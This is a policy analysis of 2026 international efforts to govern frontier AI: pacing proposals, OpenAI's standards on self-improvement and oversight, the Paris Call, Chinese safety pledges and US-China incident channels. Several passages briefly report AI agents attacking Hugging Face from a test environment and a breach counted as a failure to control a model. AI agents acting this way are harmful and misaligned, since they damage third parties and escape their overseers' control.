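The signatories disagreed about what the tools should be and who should design them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted coordination that would actually slow the race, Business Standard reported. His colleague Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling, according to The Decoder. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman wanted the labs to begin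 before Washington did. Business Standard quotes him as writing that he would "also like to see labs start designing these mechanisms voluntarily", so he seems to have wanted this in addition to government work.

In early September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) made the same request directly to the companies. It called on all frontier labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let third parties verify it, because government was likely to move too slowly. The letter did not present the framework as a substitute for state, federal or international action.

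Labs know best which signs of progress they can measure, and they could start measuring them immediately. But they also have the most to lose from a binding limit, and agreeing on one among themselves could violate antitrust law, which is why Amodei wanted a waiver. It would therefore make sense for labs to develop the measurements and for governments to decide what should happen when a measurement passes a threshold. OpenAI's next proposal divided the work roughly this way.

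### The September proposal and AI that improves itself

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, focused on recursive self-improvement, which Altman's July article had not mentioned. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the company said fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". The company warned that, without care, people could lose the ability to oversee research they no longer understood.

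OpenAI asked the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards on three subjects. The first was how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much of a company's research AI systems carry out on their own. The second was human oversight, particularly which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person. The third was how to classify and report incidents, with common levels of severity. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) adds that the company wanted the incident standards to cover testing as well as the period after release, so they would apply to an episode like the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test environment.

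The figure for automated research would be especially useful to governments and rival labs as an early sign that a company was about to speed up. But somebody would have to verify it, because a lab that was pulling ahead would have good reason to report a low number.

OpenAI wanted CAISI (the Commerce Department's AI testing centre) and national industry bodies to run the process. It would build on safety institutes in ten countries, including Kenya, India and Singapore. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the company hoped to solve three problems: national rules were diverging, countries found it hard to act alone, and only a few had the necessary expertise. But CAISI was not a reliable body to run this. Hyperdimensional had reported in June that the administration had fired CAISI's new head within days and that the centre's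 remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of that spring's crisis over Anthropic's models.

The September standards were also weaker than the July forum. They "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to adopt them. Press accounts of the proposal don't mention access in return for compliance. If OpenAI has dropped that offer, the standards' quality is the only reason for a government to choose them over others. The change may have been tactical, since the US government could more easily lead a plan that asks little of it.

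Two days later Altman addressed the UN Security Council. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the meeting as the council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman repeated the call for common standards and said that countries should be able to use them to compare evidence and verify compliance. He also went further than the written proposal, saying that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. He called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%. Nobody can show that a frontier model carries zero risk, so in practice someone would have to decide how strong the case must be, but the standards Altman was asking for required no one's approval.

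Yoshua Bengio, who spoke before Altman, told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying that the race "is the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves". Altman replied, in part, that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

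The larger difficulty was that the United States, which Altman wanted to lead the forum, did not seem willing. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports. At the Council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The voluntary standards that OpenAI proposed in September could fit within that position, but a forum with the power to audit companies and govern American labs probably could not.

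OpenAI has since returned to proposing firmer limits. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues that developers should pass successive capability thresholds only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and has published its own progress so that others can compare. Developers would need to calculate the score in the same way, on the same text, and keep that text out of their training data. Otherwise the scores could wrongly place a developer above or below a threshold.

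## The Paris Call of November 2026 and the other international declarations

After hosting the June 2026 G7 summit, where Sam Altman pitched his forum, President Emmanuel Macron of France kept up the contacts between political leaders and AI executives. On 9 November he brought together about fifty people, in Paris and online, to discuss the risks of the most advanced models. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which shares part of its name with the 2018 Paris Call on cybersecurity.

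Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups signed the same text. Earlier AI texts had not combined signatories in this way. In Seoul, two governments announced a pledge, but only companies made it. In Washington, one president signed alongside companies from his own country.

### Who attended and who signed

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories as of 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The civil society groups were LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation), SaferAI (a campaign group), AI Safety Connect and Ifri (a French think tank on international relations). The declaration remains open to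 new endorsements, so the list may have grown.

More governments attended than signed. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), citing a communiqué from the Élysée (the French president's office), reports that the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. None of the four countries is on the official list of signatories, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the endorsers. Fewer than half as many parties signed as took part, although Macron wrote afterwards that he had secured "commitments from everyone", in the translation in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*. Some signatories were not there. Executives from only seven companies attended, so at least three of the ten companies signed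 without attending.

None of the four governments seems to have explained publicly why it did not sign. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, came closest when she supported more exchanges between countries on assessing risk but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*. In its press release, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), the British government thanks Macron for his work on international cooperation but doesn't mention the declaration. The American position is easier to guess, since President Trump told the UN in September that his country rejected any global scheme to control AI.

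*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the six companies behind the White House accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris. Because Google did not sign, the three companies planning SAFA did not act together. The Call's content is unlikely to be the reason, since Google had accepted the EU's much more demanding Code of Practice.

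Several of the companies that signed are not frontier developers in the usual sense. For example, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters. Only Mistral and Cohere have their headquarters in countries whose governments signed. The other eight companies are based in the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan. The six governments that signed can regulate what those eight sell in their markets, but they have little direct authority over what happens in laboratories outside their borders.

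No official EU representative appeared on the list of participants either, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a German news agency report that asks whether Macron was bypassing the EU. France, Finland and the Netherlands are EU members, and the EU's AI Office already enforces rules on the same subjects. If the signatories develop their own format for evaluations, a company such as Mistral may have to report the same tests twice, unless the Office accepts the new format.

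### What each group promised

The text's three main commitments cover evaluation, responsibility and sharing information. Some duties apply to everyone and others to only one group. The right-hand column of the table gives the closest precedent in earlier laws, pledges and proposals.

| Who | Promise | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Inform the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | The Seoul pledge; California's and New York's laws |
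| Developers | Make it possible for qualified independent experts to evaluate the models | The external auditor in the White House accord |
| Developers | Set up ways to interrupt a model's operation | The Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks are too high |
| Developers | Strengthen their internal oversight | The internal team and board committee in the White House accord |
| Governments | Open secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers | Whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 |
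| Governments | Clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders | California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed |
| Everyone | Establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | OpenAI's September proposal for technical standards |
| Everyone | Publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository | None among the company pledges |
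| Everyone | Strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents | Incident reporting under the EU and state laws |

The developers' duties are mostly familiar. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had already accepted stricter versions of several of them in Europe by signing the EU's Code of Practice. For these four companies, the Paris Call would mainly extend some of the same practices to countries such as Canada and Bahrain.

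The promise to set up means of interruption is more specific than most. A company can easily keep it for a model that runs on its own servers, because it can cut off access. The promise is much harder to keep for a model with published weights, because the developer cannot recall them. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and Hugging Face distributes them. Either the promise covers only models that a company hosts, or Mistral and Hugging Face have promised something that nobody currently knows how to do. Having a way to interrupt a model also doesn't settle when to use it. At Seoul, each company at least had to name a level of risk that it would not accept.

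The governments' duties are the newest part. Whistleblower channels would help regulators learn about problems a company had chosen not to report. But employees need protection from retaliation as well as confidentiality. An engineer at OpenAI could presumably write to a French channel, but if her employer in California found out and dismissed her, the French government could do little for her, and California's own law would be more useful.

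Liability for damage that a model causes in another country was a sensible subject for governments to take on, because no company can settle it alone. According to Global News, the text calls for legal frameworks that give companies "certainty" and also protect citizens "in case of large-scale damages". These aims can conflict. A low cap on compensation would give a developer much more certainty but leave most victims unpaid, while unlimited liability would compensate most victims but give the developer little certainty. The word "clarify" fits either outcome, which may be why companies and governments could both sign the text.

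### The promise to warn other countries

The most useful of the common duties might be sharing alerts about "serious cyber and AI control incidents", a phrase Global News quotes from the text. The signatories will also consider creating a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

The Medicare breach, which OpenAI disclosed to Australia months late, is a good test of this promise. It was both a cyber incident and a failure to control a model. If the Paris Call had existed then, OpenAI could still have replied that the incident was not serious, because the stolen information was not sensitive, and that Australia had not signed. A common severity scale, like the one OpenAI proposed in September, would deal with the first excuse, but the second would remain unless the signatories agreed to warn every country affected.

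Limiting the warnings to signatories would be bad for safety, but it would give governments a reason to join, and they currently have few others. Governments that stay out will still be able to read the public repository, and neither the press accounts nor the published parts of the text include anything like the access to frontier models that Altman's forum would offer its members. A government such as Sierra Leone's would mainly gain a place in the group that works out the common framework. That place might be valuable if the framework becomes widely used, but participating takes staff time that a small ministry may not have.

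### How firm the wording is

In one sentence, worded almost like a law, the text's signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities" throughout a model's life and under those authorities' oversight.

In practice, this promise matters only where an authority has recognised a standard without making it compulsory. A company has to obey a legally binding standard whether or not it signs, and where a country has no standards, there is nothing to comply with. Suppose that SAFA publishes a format for reporting incidents and the Canadian government recognises it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere would then have publicly promised to follow it strictly, under Canadian oversight, although Canada's parliament had never voted on it. A standard written by companies could gain official standing this way much faster than through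 legislation. Courts still could not enforce it as a standard, and a government that recognised a weak standard would give it credibility.

Other passages are softer. The framework "would be supported by" common technical standards, and the repository "could encompass" test protocols, benchmarking tools and stress test results. Stanciuc reports that outside testing is to take place "where appropriate", which is close to the "as appropriate" that left companies so much freedom in the Seoul pledge. The promise to publish evaluation findings is firmer, since the signatories "agree" to do it, but it covers only findings that are not sensitive. If each company decides what counts as sensitive, it can withhold the results that matter most. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon would be dangerous. A government institute could see the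 full results and confirm that the published summary was fair.

The government AI institutes that are the obvious candidates for that work already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The signatories "recognize the role" that such networks "can play" in making evaluation methods and results easier to compare and accessible to countries in different regions. This wording encourages the network but gives it no task, budget or right to see a model. Still, relying on an existing network may allow specialists from Britain and Japan to help build the common methods, even though their governments did not sign. Both countries offered their national institutes' expertise around the time of the meeting.

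The official versions of the text differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", while the Canadian version omits verification. The passage is in the introduction, so it creates no duty in either version. The omission is still unfortunate because the text relies on voluntary promises.

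The Dutch foreign ministry published the text on Government.nl under a different name, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and labeled it a diplomatic statement. The label fairly describes its legal status, because the text fails the UN's tests for a treaty, since companies signed it, and the governments made only political commitments.

### Is it too weak, or just a start?

The French AI safety group CeSIA immediately concluded that the Call lacked effective means of enforcement. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limit on risk. According to Libnanews, the Élysée's communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions. The Canadian technology publication BetaKit says the commitments may achieve little without the United States and China, whose companies lead the field.

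Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to anything in the statement, but that regulators needed to follow it up and voluntary standards had not worked before. He also doubted that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, likes regulators. Carney has another reason to regulate lightly, since his government had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the companies it would oversee.

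The results of the Seoul pledge support the critics. It had a deadline and a clear test, and many signatories still failed to publish a proper safety framework. The Paris Call doesn't even have a deadline, so nobody will be able to say when a company has broken its commitment. Its signatories could still set one. The White House accord also had no dates in September, and its signatories agreed on several in December.

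Macron argued that AI was advancing quickly, that it posed real risks to collective security and that the participants had to act together. He has not publicly argued for a small group as such, but his argument favours starting with whoever is willing, as does the text's emphasis on "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results". Six governments and ten companies can begin work on a common evaluation format next month, whereas a negotiation among all UN members could take years, and the United States could then refuse to join. Developers also have technical knowledge needed to design the format. The Élysée presented their participation as the main achievement, and President Alexander Stubb of Finland welcomed the presence of business leaders.

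This argument has considerable merit, but founders of a small group usually expect a stricter text in return for having fewer members, and the Paris text is about as loose as one that the whole world might have signed. Its value will depend on whether the signatories produce the evaluation format and the repository, and if neither exists by the end of 2027, the critics will have been right.

### Britain's plan for the G20

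Britain may have held back because it wants to lead its own process. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, with AI and work on international standards at the top of its agenda, according to the press release on the November call. Unlike the Paris group, the G20 includes the United States and China.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave more details at the start of December, according to the Arabic-language news site elbalad.news. He warned of a point at which AI systems could improve themselves with little or no human direction, and said the technology must not pass it unchecked. He wanted people to be able to detect faults and intervene, developers to be open about the risks they find, and independent experts to test the most advanced models. He had asked Britain's AI Security Institute to write new international standards with industry, and offered its expertise to other countries.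 He would also chair a new committee of ministers on AI.

Nearly all of this matches the Paris Call, so Britain probably did not object to its substance. Carney, who had signed in Paris, welcomed the British plan and said Canada was ready to work with Britain and its G20 partners.

The plan also lets companies contribute early to an international text. A government institute would control the drafting, and the companies would supply the technical detail. The EU produced its Code of Practice in a similar way, except that it already had a law for the Code to explain.

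### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September, seven weeks before the Paris meeting, Stubb and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Only political leaders endorsed it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* counts 22 of them, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

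The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and set up systems for sharing reports of serious incidents. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, to avoid widening the gap between countries that can benefit from AI and those that cannot.

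Their most ambitious request was for UN members to explore creating a new institution within the UN framework. It could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI systems crossed defined capability thresholds. Governments now learn about a dangerous new ability when a company announces it or when something goes wrong, and they have no agreed point at which to meet. Thresholds would set that point in advance, although bringing governments together is a more modest power than stopping development.

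The leaders did not specify the thresholds, and their statement does not create an agency or require anyone to test anything. Trump made his speech against global control of AI the day after they published it. An institution could start without the United States, but it would have no authority over the country where most frontier developers work.

The Paris Call cites this statement as part of its groundwork, and at least three countries, Canada, Finland and Norway, supported both. Yet the Call weakened the statement's stronger demands. It replaced mandatory testing with evaluation "where appropriate", and the UN institution with an undertaking to consider a mechanism for cooperation. Companies took part this time, which may partly explain the change, but France, which hosted the meeting, had not endorsed the earlier statement either. It was also easier for the 22 leaders to call for mandatory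 testing because they did not need any developer to agree to it.

They could also have made testing mandatory in their own countries without developers' consent. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was one of the 22, and on 10 November his government announced a law that would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation. Australia had not signed the Paris Call the day before. A government that is ready to legislate may see little value in a voluntary text.

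### Guterres's deadline and the Dumfries House Principles

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the leaders' statement in September. He said that UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and explore an institution like the one the leaders had described. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

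A political declaration is possible within a year, but a treaty almost certainly could not enter into force that quickly. The Council of Europe's convention on AI was still waiting for ratifications more than two years after its adoption, although the governments behind it broadly agreed with each other. Guterres cannot compel governments to negotiate, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press them to meet the deadline. The deadline may still be useful to governments that want to move quickly. Work done for the British presidency of the G20 would fall within the same twelve months, and a finished evaluation format from the Paris group would give negotiators a starting point.

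The Dumfries House Principles followed in December. A foundation outside both government and industry drafted them, and companies signed them. Having an outside author removes the objection that SAFA's founders would be writing rules to suit themselves. It may also lower the antitrust risk a little, because rivals can each accept the text without negotiating its terms with one another.

But a foundation depends on the companies' consent as much as the hosts of the Seoul summit did. If it writes a rule that OpenAI or Google finds too expensive, the company can decline to sign, and the foundation can't threaten it with regulation or loss of market access. Governments could later adopt the foundation's principles by any of the usual routes, and might do so more willingly than they would adopt a text that carried the name of a single American company.

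### Which demands recur

The next table compares the declarations and requests that political leaders and UN Secretary-General Guterres made between September and November. Guterres's column includes the ideas he supported in September.

| Demand | Call for Control | 2026 Paris Call | Guterres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Yes | Yes, for evaluation and risk management | Yes |
| Independent checks | Mandatory testing and independent evaluation | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" | Independent oversight |
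| Sharing of serious incidents | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| International institution | Explore one within the UN | Consider a mechanism for cooperation | Explore one |
| Shared capability thresholds | Yes, as a reason for governments to meet | No | Yes, for the same purpose |
| Means of interrupting a model | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| Whistleblower channels | None reported | Yes | None reported |
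| Clearer liability | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| Public repository of results | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| Deadline | None reported | No | One year |

Common standards and some kind of independent check appear in all three columns, as well as in Burnham's plan and OpenAI's proposals. A government that wanted the widest possible agreement on a frontier text would probably begin with these two. Despite the similar wording, however, the texts differ on who does the checking. Under the Paris Call, a company could choose and pay its evaluator, much as it would under the White House accord, while the "independent oversight" Guterres wants suggests an evaluator the company did not choose.

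The demands found only in the Paris Call are mostly practical, perhaps because companies and regulators had to say what they would do. A government can open a whistleblower channel or amend its liability law without waiting for a treaty. The UN institution and the thresholds first require agreement from many countries, including some that have already refused.

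## China's developers and the talks between Washington and Beijing

No Chinese company or ministry signed the 2026 Paris Call, and all six companies behind the White House accord are American. Chinese developers publish the strongest models that anyone can download, and these models are only months behind the frontier. If a common framework never covers these developers, its signatories will keep competing with rivals that follow different rules. American companies cannot solve this by inviting DeepSeek to join, because the Chinese government guides its industry's safety pledges and is holding its own talks with Washington.

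### The promises of seventeen Chinese companies

On 24 December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) launched its AI Safety Commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies signed. The alliance works closely with CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The signatories included DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud arm. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not among them.

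The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains six promises. A company will put someone in charge of safety, with a team to assess risks, and will test each model before releasing or updating it. It will protect its training data and its customers' data, and look for weaknesses in the hardware and software that its models run on. It will also tell the public what its models can and cannot do, and study the risks of newer applications such as agents and robots.

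Much of this resembles the Seoul pledge. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) finds some identical language and concludes that Seoul probably inspired the Chinese text directly. The organisers of the Seoul pledge had approached Chinese companies before that summit, but only Zhipu signed there. Seven months later, most of the industry signed the domestic text. MLex (2025) reported that another start-up, 01.AI, joined the Seoul pledge in February 2025.

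Signatories of the Chinese text set "realistic safety risk baselines", but they do not make the strongest Seoul promise, which is to withhold a model, or stop developing it, if it exceeds one. They prioritize testing how models perform in fields such as education, healthcare and finance, and the text never mentions weapons. Singer suggests that the government, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, did not want red lines to look like a new round of restrictions. The Chinese text is more detailed than Seoul in other areas, particularly data security. It also mentions taking "appropriate" safety measures when a company releases an open-source model.

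Unlike the Seoul pledge, the Chinese pledge also had an organization, CAICT, responsible for following up with signatories. CAICT asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and the datasets they use for testing, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as examples of how to evaluate risk.

In July 2025 CAICT and several research institutes presented a revised version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, state-backed labs and think tanks that describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The revision added commitments to cooperate internationally and to guard against misuse in "high-risk scenarios", but dropped a line from 2024 about assessing "uncontrollable elements" in AI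 agents. That risk became much harder to ignore a year later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. Its absence may mean less than it seems, because the members of CnAISDA launched the revised text in their own name. Zhipu and the other Chinese signatories have not delivered the frameworks they promised at Seoul, which is a more serious failure.

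The most detailed Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 the lab published a process, written with Concordia AI, for monitoring and managing frontier risks. The two then used it to evaluate Chinese and foreign models for risks that Chinese evaluators had mostly neglected, including deception and help with biological and chemical weapons. The lab ran its tests on Inspect, software made by Britain's AI Security Institute, so British and Chinese evaluators already share some tools.

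The leaders of a company without a framework may still be concerned about the risks. In October 2025 Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) checked eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found no other corporate leader who had signed.

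### How pledges become rules in China

AIIA pledges have led to regulation before. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials wrote recommendations and a joint industry pledge, and Singer traces China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to these documents. Chinese officials therefore helped write the commitments that preceded the law, whereas California's legislators started from a practice that companies had developed themselves. For this reason, a Chinese pledge is probably better evidence of future law than an American one, but weaker evidence of what the companies would choose on their own.

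Technical standards may supply some of what the pledge leaves out. In January 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a draft plan covering 24 current and future standards. The plan proposed a guide to guardrails against loss of control, although Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing the guide. In September 2025 the committee updated its general framework for AI safety to cover a system's whole life cycle. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the committee attributed the update to breakthroughs that had been "beyond expectation".

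Legislation has been slower. In March 2025 China's legislature promised only more research on an AI law. That October China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, which says the state will improve ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. On 3 November 2026 the national economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. If the earlier pattern holds, much of the legislation's content will come from the 2024 commitments and TC260's standards. Foreigners who want to influence it should probably talk to CAICT and TC260 before talking to the companies.

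China wants the United Nations to play the central role in international AI governance. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called unrestrained competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely but neglected danger. Six months later, Premier Li Qiang backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026.

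According to AI Frontiers, this diplomacy is mostly about spreading the technology, and frontier safety comes second. The diplomacy also competes directly with Sam Altman's forum, because Chinese developers already give their models away without asking for rules or audits in return. CnAISDA's founding document does call for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic risks, which is close to what 22 leaders asked for in September's Call for Control. But in 2025 the association had no dedicated staff or budget.

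### What the two governments said and what they wrote down

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. According to the South China Morning Post (2026), China's foreign ministry confirmed after the first meeting, in Beijing, that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Economic officials met in New York before the second meeting and discussed giving each other early warning of threats, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News).

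The September summit in Washington produced the only written commitments. Each government published its own summary, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the summaries, the governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and China promised it "in November". Neither text is a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). According to Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026), the published information does not specify the channel's format, which institutions would run it or what they would do after an alert.

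Almost everything since then has been oral. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This was the official statement closest to what the companies' own frameworks cover. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

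| Subject | Who announced it | Written form |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, September | Both governments' summaries |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Both summaries, without thresholds or procedures |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, 10 November | His prepared speech, as an expectation |
| AI always under human control | Xi, 19 November | China's account of the meeting, as Xi's own words |
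| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, 20 November | None |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, 20 November | None |

The agreement on military AI received the most attention, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. Bessent described it in two different ways in one interview, quoted at length in Frudd (2026), *Bessent*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an attack. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, says that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

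Trump has said different things about regulating AI. In September he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not share its lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". On his way home he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, Frudd reports. These statements are compatible if Trump wants a deal between the two countries and rejects a global body. He could then accept a text that both governments adopt separately, but probably not one that involves an international agency.

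In China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure human control. The article does not record Trump's agreement.

The incident channel is the most practical result, and it depends on companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major developers to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Washington is not ready for this because American developers are legally required to report mainly to states such as California, so the federal government might not know about an incident it had promised to pass on. On 17 November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due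 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel.

If American labs adopted a severity scale for accidents like the one OpenAI proposed in September, and CAICT could use it too, the two governments would have a threshold ready when they needed one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on. A shared accident scale would require less of them than almost anything else on the agenda.

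### What each side would need to see

Suppose both governments promised to stop their developers from releasing any model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon. Each would want to know what the other country's models can do, whether its labs have stronger ones that they have not released, and whether they are training a large new model. Outsiders can answer some of these questions today.

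| Question | What a rival can check from outside | What needs the developer's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| What can a model with published weights do? | Download it and test it | Very little |
| What can a model on a company's own servers do? | Test it through a customer account; read published results | Testing with the safeguards switched off |
| Is a large training run under way? | Chip sales, satellite images, power use | Data-centre records and inspections |
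| What can an unreleased model do? | Almost nothing | Testing inside the lab |
| Does the developer follow its own framework? | Published reports, whistleblowers | Internal records and interviews |

The first two rows favour the United States. An American institute can download a DeepSeek model, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as it likes. A Chinese institute cannot do this with OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models, because the companies keep the weights on their own servers. China's released models are therefore easier to check than America's, though people often assume that China would be the harder country to check.

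Chip records help answer the third question, as a rough calculation shows. Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that the United States licenses for sale to China, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would need 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds on one chip, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A data centre with 30,000 of these chips could finish in a little over three months. One with 3,000 would take more than two and a half years, so an inspector who trusted the count could almost rule out such a run there. But the inspector could not tell from the count whether the resulting model is dangerous, and a developer could divide the work among several sites.

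American export policy makes it harder to count the chips Chinese developers use. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were building their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington has no record of those chips, as it would of chips sold under an American licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but if those developers had continued renting chips in third countries, the data centres' owners could have kept records of what they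 trained there.

Inspectors would need intrusive access to answer the other questions. A developer could, for example, save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data it used between them. Inspectors would pick one interval at random, repeat that part of the training on their own chips and check that they got roughly the same model. This would catch a developer that had lied about how it trained the model. But it would also show the inspectors the developer's data and methods, which it most wants to hide from a rival. The two sides could run these checks in a secure facility in a third country, if they found one they both trusted.

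None of this would verify that the promise on military AI was being kept. Even an inspector in a command centre could not easily tell whether an officer had assessed a target or simply approved the software's suggestion.

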